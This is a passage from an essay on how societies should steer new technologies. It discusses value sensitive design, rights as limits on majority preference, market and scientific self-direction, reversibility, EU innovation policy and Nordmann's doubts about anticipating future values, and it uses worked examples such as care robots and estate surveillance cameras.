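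Translation is useful because it makes a claim easier to challenge, but it gives no way to tell when the claim has survived enough challenges to act on. The paper describes its method as only a beginning. Any real discussion also falls short of the ideal. *Democratic majority principle in trouble?* predicts that real discussions will end in compromises that a majority can accept, not in consensus, and the estate already had a majority.

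Discourse ethics is procedural, since it tells people how to test rules but does not supply them. The critics who rely on it therefore agree with proceduralists that values should come out of discussion, but disagree about what makes a discussion good enough. They require reasons that everyone affected could accept, whereas an ordinary consultation requires only that everyone was heard.

### Sorting values from preferences in design

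Engineers face the same problem on a smaller scale. In value sensitive design, which the American researcher Batya Friedman and her colleagues developed from the 1990s, engineers build human values into a technology as they design it. A team identifies the people and values at stake, interviews or surveys those people, and adjusts the design to support the values it finds. The method includes a starting list of thirteen values, including privacy, autonomy, trust, calmness and freedom from bias.

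Friedman and her colleague David Hendry deliberately adopt no ethical theory because they consider moral discourse "rife with disagreement". *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces how the method's founders have changed their position on universal values. They were vaguely open to the idea at first, later became certain that some values are universal, and more recently have declined to give a definitive answer.

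The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits objected in *What values in design?* (2011) that value sensitive design cannot tell "genuine moral values from mere preferences, wishes, and whims". If residents tell an interviewer that they value security, quiet and knowing what the neighbours are up to, the designer has no way to decide which of these deserve a place in the design. Jacobs and Huldtgren (2018) develop this objection in *Why value sensitive design needs ethical commitments*. They argue that surveys can show that people hold a value, but not that they should hold it. Inferring directly that people should hold a value because they do is what they call the naturalistic fallacy, and it would remain a fallacy even if everyone held the value.

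The charge of fallacy is less damaging than it sounds. An advocate of steering can reason that the residents want the cameras, that an estate should do what its residents want after a fair discussion, and that the estate should therefore install them. This argument is valid because its second premise is already a moral one. That premise resembles the normative rationale for participation, though it goes further. Jacobs and Huldtgren show that the advocate needs such a premise and has to defend it, and the housing estate example is a reason to doubt this one.

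Preferences can also mislead because people who have long been deprived often learn to want less, as the economist Amartya Sen has stressed in his work on poverty. If half of the 100 had grown so used to guards that they voted for the system, the vote would be even more lopsided, but the stops would be no better. Sen's capability approach judges arrangements by what people are actually able to do and be. *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* (2020) adds this approach to value sensitive design, which otherwise lacks a way to ask whether stakeholders value what they ought to value.

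Jacobs and Huldtgren recommend that engineers use a theory that sits between grand theories and case-by-case reasoning, made up of several principles for a particular field. Grand theories such as "maximise happiness" and Kant's categorical imperative are too abstract to settle what a camera should record. Reasoning only from case to case doesn't work because someone needs a principle to decide which cases are alike. The best-known example of a theory in between comes from medical ethics, where Tom Beauchamp and James Childress use respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. Each principle holds unless it conflicts with an equal or stronger one, and users make it more specific until it can guide action. On the estate, "respect autonomy" might become "keep no record of a resident's movements for more than a day unless someone reports a crime".

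They say a suitable theory must explain how principles relate to obligations, justify ranking one value above another, and be simple enough for non-ethicists to use. They also expect followers of rival moral theories to agree on such principles more often than on foundations. For example, a utilitarian, who judges actions by their total benefit, and a Kantian can both support informed consent in medical research.

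Agreement on the four principles is least reliable when an estate has to weigh them against each other. A utilitarian might approve the cameras because the total benefit is 1,300 units, while a Kantian might reject them because the system uses 100 people for the benefit of the rest, though both could accept all four principles. Jacobs and Huldtgren concede that people vary greatly in how they rank and balance principles, and that it is unclear how to justify a decision between them. But *A Novel Pathway for Integrating Ethics into Digital Technology Design* (2026), which concerns assistive devices for older people, still finds that value sensitive design struggles to separate defensible ethical values from what users happen to prefer.

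### Who chooses the principles and what they require

Defenders of stakeholder steering reply that somebody has to choose the principles. Jacobs and Huldtgren would let the practitioners of value sensitive design decide which theory to use. On the estate, that would replace the preferences of 1,000 residents with those of the design team, which has no better claim to decide. The team would at least have to state its principles and defend them in public, which Jacobs and Huldtgren count as an advantage, but the residents could not vote the team out.

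In *Ethics and Values in Design*, Donia and Shaw (2021) reviewed 18 approaches to ethical design and found none that treats designers as having little power over the result. They suspect that this overlooks important influences on design, especially in companies. For example, an engineer with an excellent theory of privacy may have little power to apply it at a firm that sells logs of people's comings and goings.

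After choosing a principle, people still have to interpret it. European countries that all recognise a right to privacy have reached opposite conclusions about biometrics, the identification of people by features such as fingerprints. Von Schomberg reports that Dutch swimming pools could use biometrics to admit visitors while France prohibited the practice, and that the Netherlands stored passport biometrics in a central database, which most other member states considered disproportionate. Von Schomberg concludes that the level of intrusion people should accept is "essentially political" and that the public should debate it. This is a large concession, because it returns much of the decision to the people whose preferences the principles were supposed to limit.

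Even after people settle on an interpretation of a value, many designs remain possible. *Values and Design* says that to get from a value to a product, designers must say what the value means, find a way to measure it, and turn it into specific requirements. *Refining Value Sensitive Design* (2020) quotes the philosopher Ibo van de Poel, who says this process "is hardly deductive", since more than one specification is possible. To protect privacy, one engineer might blur faces, another might delete recordings overnight, and a third might leave out the cameras.

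These replies show that principles cannot replace judgement, but not that principles are useless or that the residents' vote was right. People who disagree about swimming pools can still agree that an estate must not single out an ethnic minority for regular stops. Even a vague rule can exclude the worst outcomes of majority preference, because they tend to be clear cases.

### Rights as limits and preferences within them

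Most writers in this debate take a middle position. Gorgoni wants to make fundamental rights non-negotiable and leave the rest to participation. He says the rights can change, but only through special procedures that protect them from a "contingent majority". Innovators and stakeholders, not only judges, can interpret these rights by working out together what they require of a new technology. The OECD's framework, with its foundational values, has a similar structure. Delft Design for Values' *What is Design for Values?* applies the idea to engineering, where designers collect stakeholders' values but also examine whether those values are morally acceptable. Von Schomberg now takes a middle position too, saying in Elephant in the Lab's *René von Schomberg on Responsible Innovation and its dimension of societal impact* that innovation policy should be both driven by values and deliberative.

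European institutions set a limit of this kind in a 2003 agreement. They could let industries and other private parties draw up some of their own rules, but not where fundamental rights or important political choices were at stake. Gorgoni notes that the agreement has lapsed and that its successor requires such rules to be compatible with fundamental rights, a looser restriction.

Airport body scanners show how a limit can change a design. Politicians promoted the machines after a man tried to blow up a flight from Amsterdam in 2009. The European Parliament approved them in 2011 on condition that passengers could refuse, the machine showed a generic figure instead of an image of the person's body, and nobody stored the result. Von Schomberg thinks proper assessment and public scrutiny could have produced these conditions much earlier.

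The estate could proceed in the same way if its managers offered more than one design.

| Design | Each of the 900 | Each of the 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras, log and guards | +2 | −5 | +1,300 |
| Cameras only, with recordings opened after a reported crime | +1 | −1 | +800 |
| Stronger locks and better lighting | +0.5 | +0.5 | +500 |

With no limits, the majority chooses the first design, but if rights rule that out, it chooses the second. The minority is then still slightly worse off than with no system at all, but much less so than under the first design, and the residents have still made a real choice. However, the estate gives up 500 units of total benefit, and a person who believes in rights has to say that the protection justifies this loss.

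The mixed view still has the problem of interpretation. A strict judge might hold that recording people who have done nothing wrong also violates their privacy. That would rule out the second design and leave only the locks, so the residents would have nothing to decide. A lenient judge might allow even the guards if they kept a record of whom they stopped. Wider limits give the residents' preferences more weight but protect the minority less. Still, a disputed limit seems better than none, because the majority must then justify the stops to someone other than itself.

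Rights also do not settle many ordinary disagreements over design. Ana and Cho rank independence and family visits differently, and a care robot that suited either of them would violate nobody's rights. Someone still has to decide whether the engineers should follow Ana's ranking, Cho's, or their own.

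## The case for leaving direction to researchers, firms and users

Some people argue that nobody has to choose between Ana's ranking and Cho's. One firm could sell a robot that does everything and another a robot that leaves meals to the family, and Ana and Cho could each buy the one they prefer, or neither. They object to any group fixing a technology's course in advance, whether by vote, discussion or treaty, because they think the group will know too little and will rule out things it has not imagined. They still think values matter, but they would rather people act on them later and case by case, as when buyers choose or refuse products, injured people sue, and legislators regulate harms that have already appeared.

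The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi defended scientists' freedom to choose the direction of their own research. The economist Friedrich Hayek supplied an argument for leaving decisions to firms and their customers. The policy analyst Adam Thierer argues that inventors should be free to try things without asking permission.

### Polanyi's self-directed science

Polanyi (1962), in *The Republic of Science*, compares research to a giant jigsaw puzzle that a group must finish quickly. Few pieces will fit together if each helper takes a share of them away, and a group directed by one person achieves no more than that person could alone. The helpers do best when they work in sight of one another, so that each can decide what to try next as the others place pieces. Scientists do much the same by reading each other's results and choosing problems that suit their abilities.

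Someone still has to keep out cranks and divide the money. Polanyi gave that job to "scientific opinion", the joint judgement of the profession. No scientist can assess all of science, but each can judge neighbouring fields, and these overlaps connect astronomy to medicine through a chain of competent people. Polanyi argued that funders should follow this joint judgement and move money towards fields that are producing good work. He acknowledged that his ideal offered "no part to the popular will".

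His main reason was that nobody can foresee what a discovery will be good for. In January 1945 he and the philosopher Bertrand Russell were asked on a BBC programme about the technical uses of Einstein's theory of relativity. Neither could think of any, although Einstein had published the theory forty years earlier and the first atomic bomb would explode within months. A citizens' panel that tried to steer physics away from weapons in 1905 would have had no basis for its choices.

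The story of the bomb also shows a limit of Polanyi's argument. By January 1945 thousands of scientists and engineers had been working on the bomb in secret for years, under government direction and towards a fixed goal. Polanyi says he has "merely set aside" the work of industrial and government laboratories, and Fehér notes that Polanyi separated pure science, which seeks truth for its own sake, from applied science, which aims to improve human life. A care robot has a practical purpose from the start, so his argument applies much better to the mathematician whose theorem ends up in its software than to the firm that builds it.

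Polanyi's evidence that steering fails even in pure science is thin. In 1945 the committee that funded British universities asked the Royal Society to list neglected subjects, so that universities could fill the gaps. Polanyi helped compile the list for chemistry and found it vague and trivial, and the universities seem to have ignored the results. He treated the episode as proof that no central authority can improve on scientists' own choices. But it involved only one committee, made up of scientists, so it can't show what patients or taxpayers might have contributed. Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, sensibly accepts Polanyi's warnings about economic influence on science while moderating his conclusions.

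### What prices can collect

Hayek (1945) argued against central economic planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. The knowledge a planner needs is scattered among millions of people, and much of it concerns temporary local circumstances, such as a ship sailing half empty or a machine standing idle. Statistics cannot convey this knowledge to a central office because they lump together things whose differences matter locally. Prices avoid this problem. If a source of tin disappears, or someone finds a new use for tin, the price rises and users everywhere economise without having to know why. Hayek applied the argument to aims as well as facts, since people use resources for ends "whose relative importance only these individuals know".

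The same reasoning counts against consultation. Suppose Ana discovers, after a month with a robot, that her daughter enjoys cooking on Sundays but resents it on Tuesdays. An earlier workshop would not have found this out, because Ana did not know it herself. But she can rent the robot for weekdays only, and if enough people do the same, the manufacturer will see that weekday rentals sell and learn what to offer without having to consult families about their preferences.

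Hayek conceded that well-chosen experts may be best placed to command scientific knowledge, and whether a petrol additive poisons people is a scientific question. A motorist in 1930 could learn nothing about it from the price at the pump. People can also learn little from prices about products that do not exist yet. When a technology is easiest to change, investors are guessing what people will want, much as a panel would be.

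Purchases also give more weight to people with more money. Suppose a firm can afford to develop only one robot. A thousand pensioners would pay up to £500 each for a machine that lifts them out of bed, and fifty rich households would pay £20,000 each for one that also cooks. The pensioners would spend at most £500,000 in total and the households £1 million. If both robots cost the same to develop and make, the firm will build the cooking robot, although twenty times as many people want the other. A defender of markets can answer that the government should give the pensioners money and still let the firm decide what to design. That is a good answer, but people would still have to decide collectively whose needs deserve the money.

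Bystanders are a harder problem because they do not buy the product. The price of leaded petrol reflected what drivers would pay for a smoother engine, but not the harm to pedestrians who breathed in the lead. A tax could have added the cost of that harm to the price, but someone would first have had to decide how bad the harm was.

### Trial by default

Thierer (2016) argues in *Permissionless Innovation* that inventors should generally not need officials' approval before they release something new. He would require anyone who wants to stop a trial to show, with a cost-benefit analysis, why it must not go ahead. He argues that societies learn by making mistakes, and that rules designed around the worst case also prevent the best outcomes. One of his examples is the genetics company 23andMe, which American regulators ordered in 2013 to stop marketing health information with its $99 home test.

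Some of Thierer's arguments apply directly to stakeholder engagement. He says that people tend to judge new risks badly, because vivid dangers stick in the mind and the past looks better than it was, and that established companies exploit these fears to protect older products. He also quotes the congressman Jim Cooper: "the future has no lobbyists". A public meeting about ride-hailing apps in 2008, for example, would have drawn plenty of taxi owners but hardly anyone who knew they would one day use the apps.

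Thierer relies on social norms, public pressure, education, voluntary standards and lawsuits to correct harms, and reserves regulation for problems that these cannot handle. He also takes up the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between exit and voice in an essay that Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* introduces. People who dislike a product or an institution can leave it (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Consultation relies on voice, whereas a market relies mostly on exit.

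On the housing estate, the 100 residents the guards keep stopping could move out or sue. Moving is expensive, and a lawsuit succeeds only if the law already forbids discrimination. Thierer's approach therefore depends on collective values too, but it applies them after some people have been harmed, when the evidence is better.

He accepts that precaution sometimes makes sense, and thinks the case for it is stronger when harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. Governments rightly restrict uranium and bazookas, and he thinks human cloning and genetic experiments call for unusual care. But in 1925 these criteria would have favoured allowing leaded petrol. Nobody could yet show that harm to the public was highly probable, and Henderson expected it to come too gradually for people to notice. Correcting the harm later through lawsuits also worked badly, because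 a child with lead in her blood could not have shown which cars it came from.

Thierer could fairly reply that workers were already dying from making the additive, a tangible and immediate harm. Even so, many effects appear only once a technology is in wide use, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains. Once a million homes have care robots and the care agencies have closed, it is misleading to call the robots' use a trial.

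### Collingridge's advice on reversibility

Collingridge preferred technologies whose mistakes are easy to repair, which places him between those who would steer technology and those who would allow trials by default. Like Hayek and Thierer, he doubted people's foresight, but he did not share Thierer's confidence that people can put things right afterwards.

Collingridge did not expect firms to keep options open by themselves. Genus and Stirling describe what he called the hedging circle, in which energy planners assume generous growth in demand as a precaution and build large power stations to meet it. Consumers use more energy because it is plentiful, and the forecast then appears to have been right. Competition can also narrow the choice, when rivals all try to perfect one kind of machine and nobody tries another. Collingridge wanted groups with different interests to share power while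 they learned from trials, each with a veto. His proposal is very different from leaving firms alone, though he never explained how to decide which groups count as affected.

Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objects that reversibility costs money, and that nobody can tell how much to pay for it without making the predictions that Collingridge had ruled out. Suppose a health service wants care robots for five years. It can buy them for £80 million or lease them for £100 million. If it returns the leased robots after a year, it pays only £40 million. If p is the chance that it will want to return them, the lease costs £(100 − 60p) million on average, which is less than £80 million only if p is above one third. A service with no idea of p therefore cannot tell whether the lease is worth the extra money.

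The objection weakens Collingridge's rule but doesn't refute it. A rough guess at p is easier than a full forecast of life with robots, and Croy himself recommends always keeping some reversible options among those under development. People may also disagree about what counts as a mistake. If family visits fall by half, Ana will want to send the robots back, but Cho may not.

### Innovation and democratisation in European policy

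In 2013 and 2014, a group of chief executives wrote to successive presidents of the European Commission, complaining that lawmakers too often put precaution ahead of innovation. To address this, a Brussels think tank called the European Risk Forum proposed assessing how any legislation under consideration would affect innovation, according to *The Innovation Principle* (Leonard, 2016). The Commission later included a version of this proposal in its guidance for officials.

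*Innovación y democratización en la política de CTI "responsable"* (Rodríguez and Urueña, 2025) uses "principle of innovation" more broadly, for the tendency of EU research policy to favour competitiveness, strategic autonomy and rapid deployment. It counters this with a "principle of democratisation", which would open the purposes of research, as well as its risks, to public debate. Both camps dislike the usual focus on regulating risk. Mario Draghi, in his 2024 report on European competitiveness, complained that precautionary rules hold companies back, while advocates of democratisation object that debates about risk never address what a technology is for.

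Rodríguez and Urueña conclude that innovation consistently takes priority. One reason is that officials assume growth, sustainability and participation all fit together, so nobody has to say which should give way. They quote a Commission document that calls for citizens to help design new solutions so that society will take them up. By that reasoning, a consultation succeeds when people accept the product, regardless of what they wanted from it. Rodríguez and Urueña presented the analysis again in 2026, in *Normative frameworks in dispute*. Another paper on the conference panel they convened with colleagues argues that references to "responsibility" in research disappeared when the EU moved to its current funding programme, Horizon Europe.

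Supporters of innovation do not think they have won. *Assessment of the State of Play of the Innovation Principle* (Renda, Dell'Aquila and colleagues, 2026) examined 219 official assessments of proposed EU laws from 2020 to 2025. Only 40, or 18 per cent, explicitly assessed effects on research and innovation, down from 35 per cent in 2017–2018, and the guidance on assessing these effects is not mandatory. ITIF, an American think tank, complains in its *Comments to the European Commission Regarding the European Innovation Act* (2025) that the planned act leaves the precautionary principle unchallenged. Rodríguez and Urueña and Renda and colleagues may both be right, since the former studied strategy documents and the latter studied the preparation of particular laws. A government can put competitiveness first in its strategy while its officials rarely measure it when preparing laws.

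The EU's innovation principle differs from what Polanyi and Hayek advocated, however, because strategic autonomy is a goal that governments set in advance, and paying firms to pursue it is a form of steering. Renda and colleagues come closer to Collingridge when they recommend guidance on reversible or incremental rules with built-in reviews, which would make the regulation itself easier to correct.

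### Where the case is strong and where it is weak

The case for leaving direction to researchers, firms and users is strongest when people can refuse a technology, its users bear most of the harm, and mistakes are easy to undo. Technologies differ widely on all three conditions.

| | Who can refuse it | Who else it affects | How easily people can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis racket | Any player | Hardly anyone | Easily |
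| Care robot | Users, while other care exists | Relatives and care workers | Easily at first, then less so |
| Estate cameras and guards | Residents who can afford to move | Visitors | Easily, apart from stops already made |
| Leaded petrol | Some drivers | Everyone who breathes street air | Over decades |
| Solar geoengineering | Nobody | Everyone | Uncertain |

The care robot shows why users need a real alternative. If the local council closes its home-care service because robots are cheaper, Ana can still refuse the robot, but she will then have nobody to help her wash. Most people who dislike the robot will take it anyway, so the manufacturer can learn little from refusals. Keeping some human carers would preserve Ana's choice, but the council would have to pay for them out of taxes.

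The argument that users can direct a technology by buying or refusing it hardly applies to solar geoengineering. Polanyi's argument could still justify leaving a physicist free to study how particles scatter sunlight, but not leaving a government free to spray them into the upper atmosphere.

Someone also has to place a technology in the table before its effects are known. In 1925 General Motors would have put leaded petrol close to the tennis racket, and Henderson near the bottom.

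## Whether people today can judge a technology's future

Henderson and General Motors had to judge leaded petrol before anyone could measure what decades of its use would do to city air. Participants in a consultation are in much the same position. Ana can give an opinion on a care robot only after someone describes life with one, and the description may be wrong. Even if it is right, people who grow up with such robots may care about different things than she does. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann, in *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, thinks these difficulties are so serious that we should give up on anticipating the new worlds technologies might bring. If he is right, the usual procedure of anticipatory governance fails at its first step, when organisers offer people several possible futures to choose from.

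### Preparedness without foresight

Nordmann disputes the idea that people prepare better when they know more about what is coming. His example is a test in which physics students had to run across a basketball court with a ball and drop it so that it bounced on a marked spot. Many dropped it directly above the spot and missed, because the ball kept moving forward, following the law of inertia. Basketball players hardly need this law to time the drop, while the students misjudged when to let go even though they knew the law and could have predicted the ball's path on paper.

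Firefighters, pilots and learner drivers also prepare for events they cannot predict. A pilot rehearses an engine failure in a thunderstorm, and a learner driver learns to expect a child to follow a ball into the road. They can prepare because similar events have happened before. Nordmann wants governments to prepare in the same way, with institutions that adapt quickly and historians who remind them that technologies never turn out as planned.

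The students' mistake shows that knowing what will happen is not enough, but not that people without practice can do without that knowledge. A basketball player has shot the ball thousands of times, whereas a government might get only one attempt at solar geoengineering. Pilots also practise on scenarios that somebody had to invent.

Nordmann's other main example is fracking, the extraction of oil and gas by fracturing rock with high-pressure fluid. Although the idea was old, fracking surprised policymakers and technology assessors because they expected the newest science to determine where energy would come from. He concludes that trying too hard to imagine the future can stop people noticing what is happening now. That may be true, but the assessors' mistake was to look only at new inventions, and a scenario in which an old technique became cheap would have helped them.

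He accepts some statements about the future, such as that sea levels will continue to rise if present trends continue, because he counts them as knowledge about the world we already live in. A world in which machines read minds would be a different one, because it depends on breakthroughs that nobody has made. A trial of the care robot in a few hundred homes extends the present by a year or two, but a society in which two generations have grown up with robot care may be as foreign to Ana as one with mind-reading machines.

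### From "if" to "then"

*If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007) describes a habit of reasoning in debates about nanotechnology and human enhancement. An argument starts with something that might be possible and ends with a consequence that demands attention now. For example, if scientists could connect brains directly to machines, then their research threatens privacy, because machines will read human minds. This reasoning leads readers to worry about mind-reading and forget that nobody knows how to do it.

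Small successes encourage people to extrapolate. In 2002, patients who could not move were able to send a computer about 2 bits of information a minute through implanted electrodes, and four years later they could send 40. According to the draft minutes of one workshop, similar progress would bring them to the speed of natural speech by 2020. But the two figures are consistent with very different forecasts. The rate would have reached 173 bits a minute in 2020 if it had risen by the same amount each year, and more than a million if it had multiplied by the same factor each year.

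Nordmann also objects that ethicists have limited attention. While philosophers discussed mind-reading, surgeons were already treating tremor and depression with electrodes deep in the brain. The treatment had disturbing effects on patients' moods, which few ethicists had examined.

One of Nordmann's examples looks weak now that human-level artificial intelligence no longer seems remote. He criticised the philosopher Nick Bostrom for arguing that people should take the possibility of such machines seriously because nobody could rule them out by about 2050. A society that had refused to discuss them until they were close would have had little time left to decide what it wanted, which is the Collingridge dilemma again. Nordmann was right that being unable to rule something out is a weak reason to believe it, but it can still be a good reason to spend some time thinking about it.

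In a related reply in 2008, the philosopher Rebecca Roache argued that scientific progress would lack ethical guidance if ethicists avoided speculative scenarios, and that they should concentrate on whatever matters most, however likely it is. Severe harms can justify preparation even when improbable. Suppose a technology has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing £10 billion of damage, and a £1 million study would halve that chance. The study prevents £5 million of damage on average, so it is worth the money. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the study prevents only £50,000 of damage on average, which is less than it costs.

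Nordmann disagrees with this view of plausibility. In *(Im)Plausibility²*, he mentions the fear that experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole that destroys the Earth. In his view, the size of the disaster does not make the idea any more worthy of sustained discussion. Roache's approach seems better when someone can put even a rough limit on the probability. Nobody can do that for a world that depends on several unknown breakthroughs, so the calculation is of little use to a funder.

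*Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* argues that speculative thinking can bring out values that people would otherwise overlook. This defence doesn't require knowing how probable the imagined futures are. Nordmann largely agrees, provided that nobody mistakes the speculation for a forecast. Philosophers have long used imagined cases, such as brains in vats, without predicting that they will occur.

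### Plausible events in plausible worlds

Most organisers of foresight exercises call their scenarios plausible, which is meant to be a weaker claim than calling them likely. Nordmann tries to define the word by ranking kinds of possibility. Time travel may not break the laws of physics, but humans cannot build a time machine. People might be able to dig a tunnel under the Atlantic, but it is not feasible with the money and infrastructure they have. Horse-drawn buses are feasible, since cities once used them, but nobody expects them to return. For Nordmann, a scenario is plausible if it is feasible and people can imagine it easily enough that they would not be very surprised if it happened.

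A scenario about a transformed future needs two of these judgements. In a world where machines can read minds, it may be plausible that the police would arrest people before they commit crimes. Someone who presents this as our future must also judge that such a world could plausibly develop from ours. Nordmann calls the combination "plausibility squared" and thinks it is intractable.

He is too pessimistic about half of the problem. A council can sensibly ask what would happen to its home-care service if robots became cheap, without deciding whether they will. Nordmann accepts this kind of reasoning as long as the council treats the world of cheap robots as imaginary. The trouble begins when the council expects that world to arrive, because it then has to know what else will change, including wages, family size and what people expect of their children.

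*Plausibility indications in future scenarios* (2013) proposes a practical standard: a scenario is plausible enough if there is sufficient evidence that it could occur. The paper applies this standard to scenarios for Phoenix, Arizona, where it is useful because evidence about a city's land, water and population exists. The standard is much less useful for scenarios about mind-reading, because the evidence would have to come from the world the scenario describes.

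Nordmann recommends two ways to remove the reference to the future from claims of that second kind. People can treat the mind-reading world as an imagined alternative and ask whether they would want public money spent on pursuing it. Or they can ask whether today's research, with no further breakthroughs, makes early arrests plausible. Few scenarios would pass the second test, and he suspects that perhaps none should.

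### What the word "future" adds to a scenario

Suppose organisers give two groups the same story about a town where robots do all the care work, telling one group that it describes a possible future and the other that it is made up. Nordmann would expect the first group to think less freely. Once people see a scenario as a possible future, they tend to ask how to prepare for it or prevent it, and to stop discussing other arrangements. Readers who believe the story is made up can act more like tourists, who look at another way of living and decide which parts they would like at home.

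Nobody seems to have run that experiment, but a related one suggests that such labels affect people's estimates. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, showed 264 people diagrams of the forces that affect deaths from COVID-19 and house prices. Each person then gave a high and a low figure for the coming months, with some asked for "surprising" figures, others for "plausible" ones and others for "probable" ones. For the median UK house price, the gap between the high and low figures averaged roughly £193,000 for "surprising", £91,000 for "plausible" and £76,000 for "probable". For COVID-19 deaths, the gaps for "plausible" and "probable" did not reliably differ.

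The volunteers also understood the two words in much the same way when the researchers asked what the words meant. Organisers who call a scenario plausible may therefore mean only that it could happen, while participants take them to mean that it probably will. The experiment used numbers and online volunteers, so it is indirect evidence about how citizens respond to stories. Still, it gives some support to Nordmann's worry, which organisers could easily address by telling participants plainly that the scenario is not a prediction.

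Nordmann also complains that foresight gives people the illusion that they can control history. He accuses technology assessors of treating the Collingridge dilemma as solvable, as if they could find the exact moment when a technology's effects are visible and change is still easy. Technologies result from many people's intentions, from politics and from accidents, and nobody designs the whole. Guston's stated ambition is more modest than the one Nordmann attacks. He wants to help bend "the long arc of technoscience more toward humane ends", which requires influence rather than control. Nordmann's complaint applies better to industrial roadmaps that fix a destination and list the steps towards it.

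### The charge of paternalism

Better forecasts would answer some of these objections, but not Nordmann's charge of paternalism. It would remain even if Ana had a perfect description of life in 2070. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A transformative technology changes the values of the people who live with it.
2. Those people will therefore judge the technology by different values from ours.
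3. We cannot imagine ourselves as people who hold those values.
4. If we judge their technology anyway, we impose our values on them, which is paternalistic.
5. Paternalism of this kind is hard to defend.

In 2007 Nordmann argued that people today should not judge the technologies of a transformed future. He rejected several ways of responding to such a future, including paternalism. People could measure it against a fixed human nature, which he considered implausible, or against present conditions, which the technology will have eliminated. They could also refuse to judge and accept whatever comes. He wanted people to ask why anyone should accept a particular promise now, instead of asking what the future will bring.

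### How technologies change values

The claim that technologies change values has good support. Philosophers use the term "technomoral change" for the way technologies and moral standards alter each other over time. Marianne Boenink, Tsjalling Swierstra and Dirk Stemerding explored it in a 2010 scenario study about experiments on humans in medical nanotechnology.

A simplified medical example shows how the process can work. Doctors now distinguish treatment from experiments, which require the patient's informed consent. Suppose tiny sensors in the body report continuously on how a drug is working, and doctors adjust the dose every hour. Each adjustment is both a treatment and a small experiment. Patients cannot consent to every one, so hospitals ask for general consent at the outset. After twenty years, people may regard a patient who withholds her data as selfish, because everyone else's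 treatment depends on shared data. That attitude makes it easier to introduce more sensors. Someone applying today's consent rule would condemn the result, but most of the patients might see nothing wrong with it.

Ibo van de Poel and Olya Kudina explain such changes with ideas from the American philosopher John Dewey. On their account, values are tools that people carry over from earlier experience and use to judge situations. A new technology can create a situation in which those values no longer give clear guidance. People may then stretch a value to fit one case, revise it more permanently, or develop a new one. In the hospital, people revise what respect for a patient requires.

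Values have often changed in the past. Hopster points out in *Future value change* that privacy once concerned mainly physical space and now also concerns information. Sustainability became a widely shared value only in the last decades of the twentieth century. Chastity has lost much of its moral importance in Western countries since the 1960s, and few people in England still think worse of someone whose parents were unmarried.

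But values change at different speeds, and some barely change. After half a century of leaded petrol, parents still did not accept lead in their children's blood. Nordmann's argument is therefore weaker for harms to health than for matters such as privacy, family duties or dignity. It is also weaker over short periods. Ana may well see family visits differently in thirty years, but most of her values will probably stay the same during a two-year trial.

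### Mapping values that people might come to hold

Nordmann says we cannot put ourselves in the position of people with different values. This is true in one sense, since a person who finds robot care cold cannot decide to find it warm. But we can understand values we do not share. A historian can explain why a Victorian family felt disgraced by an unmarried daughter's pregnancy without feeling disgraced herself. Perhaps people could understand future values in the same detached way.

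In 2021, the philosopher John Danaher proposed a method for this called "axiological futurism". As Hopster describes it, the method treats moral outlooks as points in a space of possibilities. Outlooks can differ over what is good or bad, who counts morally, which values take priority, and how people should share good things. On equality, for example, a researcher might ask whether a society places high or low importance on equal opportunity and on equal outcomes, which gives four possible positions. Ten such two-way questions produce 1,024 positions, including many that nobody has reason to worry about. Danaher gives the example of a world in which the pleasure of scratching one's knees is the only recognised good.

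Danaher would narrow the range of possible future values with evidence from psychology and history, and with philosophers' existing lists of goods, such as friendship, knowledge and health. Hopster distrusts these lists because one drawn up in 1900 would probably have left out sustainability. He recommends a stricter test based on what he calls realistic possibilities. A change in values passes if it is compatible with what we know and some positive evidence supports it, such as a known mechanism that could produce it or a historical precedent.

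Care robots might lead people to think it undignified for a daughter to wash her father. One possible mechanism is that needing a relative's help may become embarrassing once a machine can do the job in private. There is also a loose precedent, because ideas of privacy have changed before. The knee-scratching world has no such mechanism or precedent.

Hopster wants designers to study only some of the changes that pass the test. He borrows from climate science, where some researchers write storylines that describe a dangerous chain of events without giving it a probability. Designers would begin with the changes in values that would make their product most harmful, check whether those changes are realistic, and keep the design adaptable if they are. On the housing estate, for example, residents may not mind today if the cameras record who visits whom, but years of stored records would be dangerous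 if a later majority came to condemn certain friendships or religions. Managers could guard against this by deleting recordings after a day, without having to predict how opinion will change.

This only somewhat weakens the claim that we cannot know future values, because Hopster's examples are all changes that have already happened, and the mechanism behind a change is easier to find after the event. His test also brings him close to Nordmann, who thinks historical experience is the best basis for preparation. They disagree mainly about whether to call the result anticipation.

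### Whether judging the future is paternalistic

A paternalist normally overrides someone's choice for that person's own good. People who do not yet exist have made no choice to override, although decisions made today, including a decision not to consult anyone, affect what they will be able to choose. If citizens decline to judge the care robot out of respect for the people of 2070, the manufacturer and the ministry will still decide what to build, and those people will live with the results.

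Deferring to future values also gives no clear guidance, because those values depend on the decision. Ana now scores the original robot at −3. Suppose that after twenty years with it she would care about visits only as much as Cho does. She would then share Cho's score of +1.8 and be glad that the council had bought it. If the council does not buy it, she will keep her present values and be glad that it did not. She would approve of either decision afterward, so the council cannot use her later approval to choose between them.

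How her values changed matters more. If Ana cared less about visits because the robot had freed her to make new friends, her later judgement would deserve respect. If she had simply stopped expecting anyone to come, her contentment would resemble that of the deprived people in Amartya Sen's work, who have learned to want less. People today can judge how such a change came about by their own standards without claiming to know better than Ana about everything.

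The charge is most convincing when a present judgement permanently removes an option. A citizens' panel that rejects robot care for the next five years leaves its successors free to change course, but one that permanently banned all research into it would be imposing its values on people who might have welcomed the machines. Permanent adoption would impose values too, so Nordmann's argument is a better reason to keep decisions reversible than to avoid judging the technology at all.

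### Replies from anticipatory governance

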